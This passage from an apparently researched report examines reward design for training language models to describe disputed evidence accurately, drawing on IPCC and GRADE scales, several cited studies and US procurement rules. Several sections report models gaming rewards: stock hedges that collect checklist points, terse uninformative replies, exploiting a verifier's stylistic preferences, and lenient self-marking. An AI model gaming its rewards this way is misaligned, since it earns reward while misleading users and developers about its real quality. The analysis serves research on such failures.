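These claims were controversial among the public, but experts could check them, which makes them more like the smoking claim than the employment claim. Debate moved people towards a known answer. When there is no known answer, the judge of a debate is still asked to pick a winner, and Radharapu and colleagues found that AI judges usually did. A developer could instead use debates to show a preference judge the best arguments on both sides, then ask which reply describes those arguments more accurately. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study voted on the claims themselves, so their results don't show how well this would work.

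### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

The two companies have published rules for how their models should handle contested topics. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character the company wants its Claude models to have, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow the evidence, even where that conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. It also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives "where relevant" and, in the January 2026 version, several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.

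That last condition covers the employment claim and the policy claim alike, so a router would still have to separate them.

Anthropic also rules out what it calls epistemic cowardice, meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. A judge who liked hedging for its own sake would reward such answers. The honesty rules describe the answers Anthropic wants, but they don't specify who decides which questions need balance or how much agreement counts as consensus.

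Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Ranking is a form of preference judgment, and under the constitution's rules the judge would look for calibration and balance instead of agreement. It is unclear from this description whether a question about the minimum wage and jobs would be ranked, sent to a verifier, or both, and how much each would count.

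OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its February 2025 edition instructs the company's models to describe significant views fairly on topics with several perspectives, and to give more weight to views that reliable sources support. This weighting guards against false balance, unlike a bare instruction to present both sides. The instruction applies to the finished answer, so a developer using it to build a router would still have to decide who judges the sources, how much disagreement makes a topic disputed, and what reward a well-weighted answer earns.

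## Rewarding an accurate description of the evidence

The verifier can check whether an answer weighs the evidence well by comparing it with an evidence statement, which has entries for direction, strength and expert agreement. For the employment claim, "the evidence leans towards a reduction, but serious studies disagree" would then be correct, while "experts disagree" would be incomplete.

The separate entries also distinguish weak evidence from plentiful but conflicting evidence, which a single credence of 0.6 can't do.

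### Scales from climate science and medicine

Scientists already write such descriptions. Under 2010 guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence. The IPCC also has a separate scale for probabilities, on which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%.

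Medical researchers use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence for an effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Raters then lower the rating for problems such as conflicting results, or raise it for strengths such as a very large effect. The evidence on smoking and lung cancer is observational, so it would start at low, but the effect is large and increases with the number of cigarettes smoked, which would raise the rating. GRADE has no separate rating for agreement among experts, so the IPCC's pair of scales is the closer model for an answer key.

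Raters agree more when they use these scales than when they rely on intuition, though their agreement is far from perfect. Reem Mustafa and colleagues reported in 2013 that agreement between raters was about 0.7 with GRADE and about 0.3 when they judged the same evidence without it (1 would be perfect). In the same year, Nancy Berkman and colleagues found that agreement under a related system depended on how complex the evidence was, so raters may agree less about the minimum wage, where the evidence is complex. Scott Janzwood interviewed IPCC lead authors for a 2020 paper and found that they were still confused about how the panel's scales differ.

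Readers also have trouble with confidence labels. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people took "very likely" to mean a chance well below 90%, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. A model that learned to repeat "medium evidence, low agreement" would earn its reward without telling most users much, so the verifier should accept plain wording.

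### Scoring three answers to the employment claim

An evidence statement for the employment claim might look like this. The entries illustrate the format and are not a finding about minimum wages.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces employment |
| Scope | United States, effects within three years |
| Direction | Leans towards a small reduction |
| Strength | Medium: many studies, but results depend on which regions and workers they compare |
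| Agreement | Low: economists are divided |
| Last reviewed | June 2026 |

A program can't match a paragraph against this table word for word. The developer can turn the entries into a checklist and have a language model mark each item:

1. The answer says or implies that a reduction is more likely than not.
2. It says that the studies conflict.
3. It says that economists disagree.
4. It doesn't claim certainty.

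The reward is the share of items that the answer passes. The table compares this reward with grading against a key that lists the claim as "true", and with RLCR, the confidence reward, using the same key.

| Answer and stated confidence | True-or-false key | Confidence reward | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it reduces employment" (100%) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "Experts disagree" (95%) | 0 | −0.90 | 0.50 |
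| "The evidence leans towards a reduction, but studies conflict and economists are divided" (60%) | 0 | −0.36 or 0.84 | 1.00 |

The accurate summary could receive either of two confidence rewards, depending on whether the verifier counts "leans towards" as a match for "true". It ranks first only under the checklist.

### How stock hedging collects points

A slightly longer stock phrase scores much higher than "experts disagree". "The evidence is mixed, experts are divided and more research is needed" passes items 2, 3 and 4 and earns 0.75. It would earn about the same on every disputed claim in the training set, and the model could write it without knowing anything about the subject.

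GRPO would teach the model this phrase quickly. In a group of six flat assertions and two stock hedges, the advantages are those from the first section with the signs reversed. An accurate summary would still earn more reward than the stock phrase when both appeared in a group, but a model that always writes the stock phrase no longer produces summaries to reward.

The checklist also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A model that adds "and the evidence leans towards no effect" gets the direction wrong but still earns 0.75, the same as if it had named no direction. Subtracting a point for the wrong direction would fix this, because a blind guess between two directions would then gain nothing on average.

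Another possible fix is to give no credit unless the direction is right. The stock phrase would then score 0, but the flat assertion would still score 0.25, so in a group with no accurate summaries GRPO would push the model back towards asserting the claim. An item that requires something specific works better, such as "explains why the studies reach different results". To meet it, a summary has to say that the studies compare different regions and workers, which no all-purpose phrase does.

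The developer also needs settled questions, on which hedging lowers the reward. For example, the developer could pair the employment claim with the question "Does a higher minimum wage raise the pay of some low-wage workers?" The checklist for that question would require that the answer be yes and that it not suggest experts are divided.

| What the model does | Disputed question | Settled question | Average |
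|---|---|---|---|
| Always asserts | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Always uses the stock phrase | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Describes each accurately | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under GRPO, the number of settled questions matters more than the size of the penalty for hedging. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a harsher penalty would change nothing in a group that contains only assertions and stock hedges. Suppose the model can't tell settled questions from disputed ones and hedges equally often on both. Training then has no net effect on hedging if there are equal numbers of each, but it makes the model hedge less if there are twice as many settled questions.

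### What partial credit costs

*Soft-SVeRL*, by Dash, Clavier and colleagues, studies checklist rewards for following instructions. One example is a request for two mystery books in a numbered list, with authors, reasons and a closing phrase. A reply that leaves out both authors still meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8.

They say that averaging several judgments reduces the verifier's noise if its mistakes on different items are independent, but partial credit also rewards incomplete replies, such as the stock hedge.

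To see which effect is larger, they trained Command R7B, a Cohere model, on about 56,000 prompts. They scored it on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. It scored 73.9% before this training.

| Verifier | Checklist reward | One judgment of the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

The checklist helped the smaller verifier and made little difference to the larger one. A developer with a strong verifier might therefore reward only answers that meet every requirement. Under that rule, the flat assertion and the stock hedge would both earn 0. But the model would learn nothing from a group of answers in which none met every requirement.

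Scores depended heavily on the quality of the checklist. With the smaller verifier and a shorter training run, the model scored 75.1% when trained with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4% with those written by DeepSeek R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. For disputed claims, the evidence statement takes the place of the true list, so the model learns any errors in it.

Dash and colleagues also let the model mark its own replies. It became too lenient, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps. These experiments tested requirements such as format and length, which can be checked strictly, and it is harder to judge whether an answer conveys that the evidence is "medium".

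### A 1-or-0 reward that accepts a hedged answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a program retrieves web documents related to the question and the reply, and a language model checks whether the reply contradicts them. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradictions and 1 if it finds none, so no answer key or checklist is needed.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a binary reward must force a verdict. If the documents include studies on both sides, "yes, it reduces employment" and a flat "no" each contradict some of them and earn 0. The accurate summary contradicts none and earns 1. The problem described in the first section came from matching replies to a stored verdict, which a binary reward doesn't require.

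Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and compared their reward with VeriScore, a continuous reward based on the share of a reply's claims that the documents support. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures the general quality of chat replies.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long replies | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
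| Continuous reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors more and barely affected the quality of the replies. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model mostly dropped false ones. On short questions about obscure facts, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

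The two rewards differ not only in format but also in what they check, since VeriScore checks each claim for support and the binary reward checks the whole reply for contradictions. Chen and colleagues therefore tested some combinations of these features. When a continuous reward measured the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model added true but less relevant statements. When the same verifier rated replies from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's tendency to rate certain styles higher. Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at 0.5 also lowered the quality of replies. The binary reward's advantage seems to come from combining a strict verdict with a judgment of the whole reply.

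However, a contradiction check doesn't reward completeness. "Experts disagree", "I don't know" and the accurate summary all earn 1 on the employment claim, so the model has no incentive to say which way the evidence leans. The model exploited this gap in one set of runs by writing very short, uninformative replies when the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak. A stronger penalty prevented that, but it only preserves whatever detail the original model gave. It can't teach the model which way the evidence leans if the original model never mentioned it.

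The result also depends on which documents the search finds. If it finds only studies that report job losses, the flat assertion passes. Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each question by searching for the text of a stored reply, which could favour pages that agree with that reply. Conversely, if a search on smoking finds one page that denies the link to lung cancer, a literal check would fail a plain, correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested the method on biographies, trivia and science questions, and a test on disputed claims would have to address both problems.

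### Detecting claims that ignore contrary evidence

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure overclaiming more finely. Their program works in three steps:

1. A language model splits a reply into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document separately and marks the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. The program counts a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

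The main score is the share of a reply's claims that are conflicted, so lower is better. If four of six claims are conflicted, the score is 0.67. A second score takes the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim and averages it over the reply. This distinguishes an even split among the documents from a single contradicting document.

Hedging can lower the main score because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it backs only part of that claim. For example, documents that recommend vaccination and documents that list the exceptions both count as supporting "Vaccination is recommended for nearly everyone, with exceptions for some allergies."

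On 2,293 test items from earlier datasets, the method was 93.5% accurate at telling whether documents conflicted over a claim. When Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of its errors, 28 were mistakes in the datasets' own labels. Many of the conflicts had been created by planting false documents among real ones. On the items closest to real controversies, the method was 93.5% accurate when there was a conflict and 83.5% when there was none.

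They then took 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. For each, a model received the conflicting web pages and wrote a three-paragraph report. The prompt was either a basic one with no mention of conflict, one with a request for caution and hedging, or one with detailed rules, such as attributing claims to their sources and pointing out conflicts.

| Share of conflicted claims | Basic prompt | Asked to hedge | Detailed rules |
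|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

Instructions to hedge made almost no difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen3's reports score worse. This suggests that developers may need to train models as well as prompt them, but the measure may understate the effect of the instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that a careful report might include both "one group found job losses" and "another found none". The program scores these as two separate claims, each committing to one side. The models also never saw the disputed question. They wrote reports on the question's main subject, such as infinite scrolling, and had to identify the dispute from the documents.

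Telling a model about a conflict after its first answer worked better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 84.9% with retrieved documents, 86.8% with general instructions to weigh the evidence, and 89.0% when it revised its answers after seeing which claims conflicted. Revising this way raised three other models' accuracy by 1.0 to 2.4 points over documents alone. In one failure, a model changed a correct answer about chewing gum in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages were wrong.

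The study did not use the score as a training reward, and the score would need changes before it could serve as one. A claim that every document contradicts has no supporting document, so it counts as free of conflict under the main score, although the companion score would detect it. An empty reply would also count as free of conflict, because it contains no claims. The method also gives every document equal weight, so a single dissenting page is enough to make the smoking claim conflicted, as under the CLIMATE-FEVER rule.

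### Training for neutral answers

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to describe disagreements. They adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which articles describe disputes without taking part in them. Four writers produced 300 answers, some neutral and some deliberately one-sided, on 89 sensitive topics such as lowering the drinking age. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 0 to 5 for neutrality.

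The researchers started from Google's PaLM 2, an older model. They first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers. They also trained a reward model on all 300 scores and used it for reinforcement learning. In both stages they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which limits overfitting when there is little data. The test had 1,190 new questions, including 300 on topics that didn't appear in training. A language model marked the answers. It had agreed with the human verdict on 95% of the 300 human-scored examples.

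All of the models in the table also received written instructions to be neutral. The figures are for the new topics.

| Method | Neutral | Gives supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 79.7% | 30.7% | 57.0% |
| Best of ten answers, chosen by the reward model | 86.3% | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Imitation, all parameters | 92.3% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, all parameters | 95.0% | 62.9% | 38.2% |
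| Imitation, few parameters | 97.7% | 66.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, few parameters | 99.3% | 86.0% | 9.3% |

Without the instructions or any training, only 43.0% of PaLM 2's answers were neutral. Imitation accounted for most of the gain in neutrality, while reinforcement learning mainly made the answers more detailed and less simplistic. Reinforcement learning also depended on the imitation stage. On its own, with few parameters, it reached only 84.3% neutrality.

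The study shows that a few hundred careful examples can change how a model handles controversy, which is encouraging because evidence statements may be expensive to write. But the training rewarded neutrality, not accuracy. By design, answers could give widespread moral views the same weight as peer-reviewed studies, which suits the policy claim better than the employment claim. The measure of supporting details covers specific facts and examples, but its definition doesn't require them to be true.

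Hoffmann and colleagues also left topics with a scientific consensus out of the training set, and their test questions were about controversies too. Nobody checked whether the trained model would wrongly present two sides of a settled question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Measuring false balance

False balance understates strong evidence, which is the opposite of the error that true-or-false keys produce, and careless rewards for hedging would encourage it.

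In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) for false balance on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. He kept the question the same but varied how sceptical the user sounded. If models tell users what they want to hear, a sceptical user should get more "both sides" answers.

That did not happen in single replies about climate change. A program counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus, and their rate in Llama's replies rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, and Mistral's barely changed. Llama's hedging and false-balance phrases were about as rare with the sceptical user as with the neutral one. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's replies and found the one to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6% of cases.

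The pattern was weaker elsewhere. When a sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, Llama's assertion of the consensus fell by 0.050, whereas it had risen by 0.133 on climate myths. Qwen did not show this reversal on vaccines. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated facts less firmly.

These results are mildly reassuring about the three models, but they don't show how newer or larger ones behave. The main measure counts listed phrases, and a model can undermine a consensus without using any of them. The longer conversations covered a modest number of questions, as Cheon acknowledges. He also studied finished models, not the effect of a new reward, so false balance could still appear in a model trained on hedging checklists.

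Measures of even-handedness can't detect false balance either. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each source contributes to a summary and scores how unequal the contributions are, from 0 (perfectly even) to 100 (complete reliance on one source). On questions with differing perspectives, GPT-5 scored 29.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31.0. Some of the unevenness comes from the order of the sources rather than the quality of the evidence. In one type of task, Llama 3.1 8B drew 69% of its content from whichever source came first.

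Yang and colleagues treat all sources in these summaries as equally valid. That is reasonable for their questions, but on the smoking claim, a summary would get the best possible score by giving a tobacco company's press release as much weight as a large medical study.

An evidence statement allows a better test because it records how strong the evidence should sound. A developer could count how often a model presents settled claims as disputed and, separately, how often it presents disputed claims as settled. If the developer instead averaged overstatement and understatement into a single score, the errors could cancel out, and a model that hedged about the harms of smoking but sounded certain about the effects of the minimum wage could look perfectly calibrated.

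### The US government's uncertainty requirement

The US government now asks for this kind of honesty in the language models it buys. Under a principle called truth-seeking, Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Federal Register, 2025). A companion principle, ideological neutrality, prohibits models from slanting their responses towards ideological dogmas.

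The order leaves the details to the White House budget office. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), instructs agencies to obtain from vendors an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies that want more can ask how the model's standing instructions handle incomplete or contradictory information, and can request benchmark scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. The memo doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score.

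Agencies had until March 2026 to update their rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that requires "appropriate benchmarks" and, where feasible, ambiguity tests, again without naming any. Contractors must re-verify compliance every year, and the government can withhold payment or end the contract if they fail to fix a violation. The letter introducing the clause repeats the order's wording about uncertainty, but the clause defines truth-seeking as factual, grounded and accurate output "with documented limitations". A contractor might satisfy that definition with a page of warnings to users, regardless of the model's output on disputed claims.

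The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted its own contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The March version would have let the government test a system's truthfulness at any time without disclosing its test methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). After contractors objected, the agency published a substantially revised version for comment in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

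The order, the budget office's memo and the Department of Energy's clause therefore require models to acknowledge uncertainty, or at least to document their limits, but don't define a test for it. If a test contained only questions on which the evidence conflicts, a model could pass by answering "experts disagree" every time.
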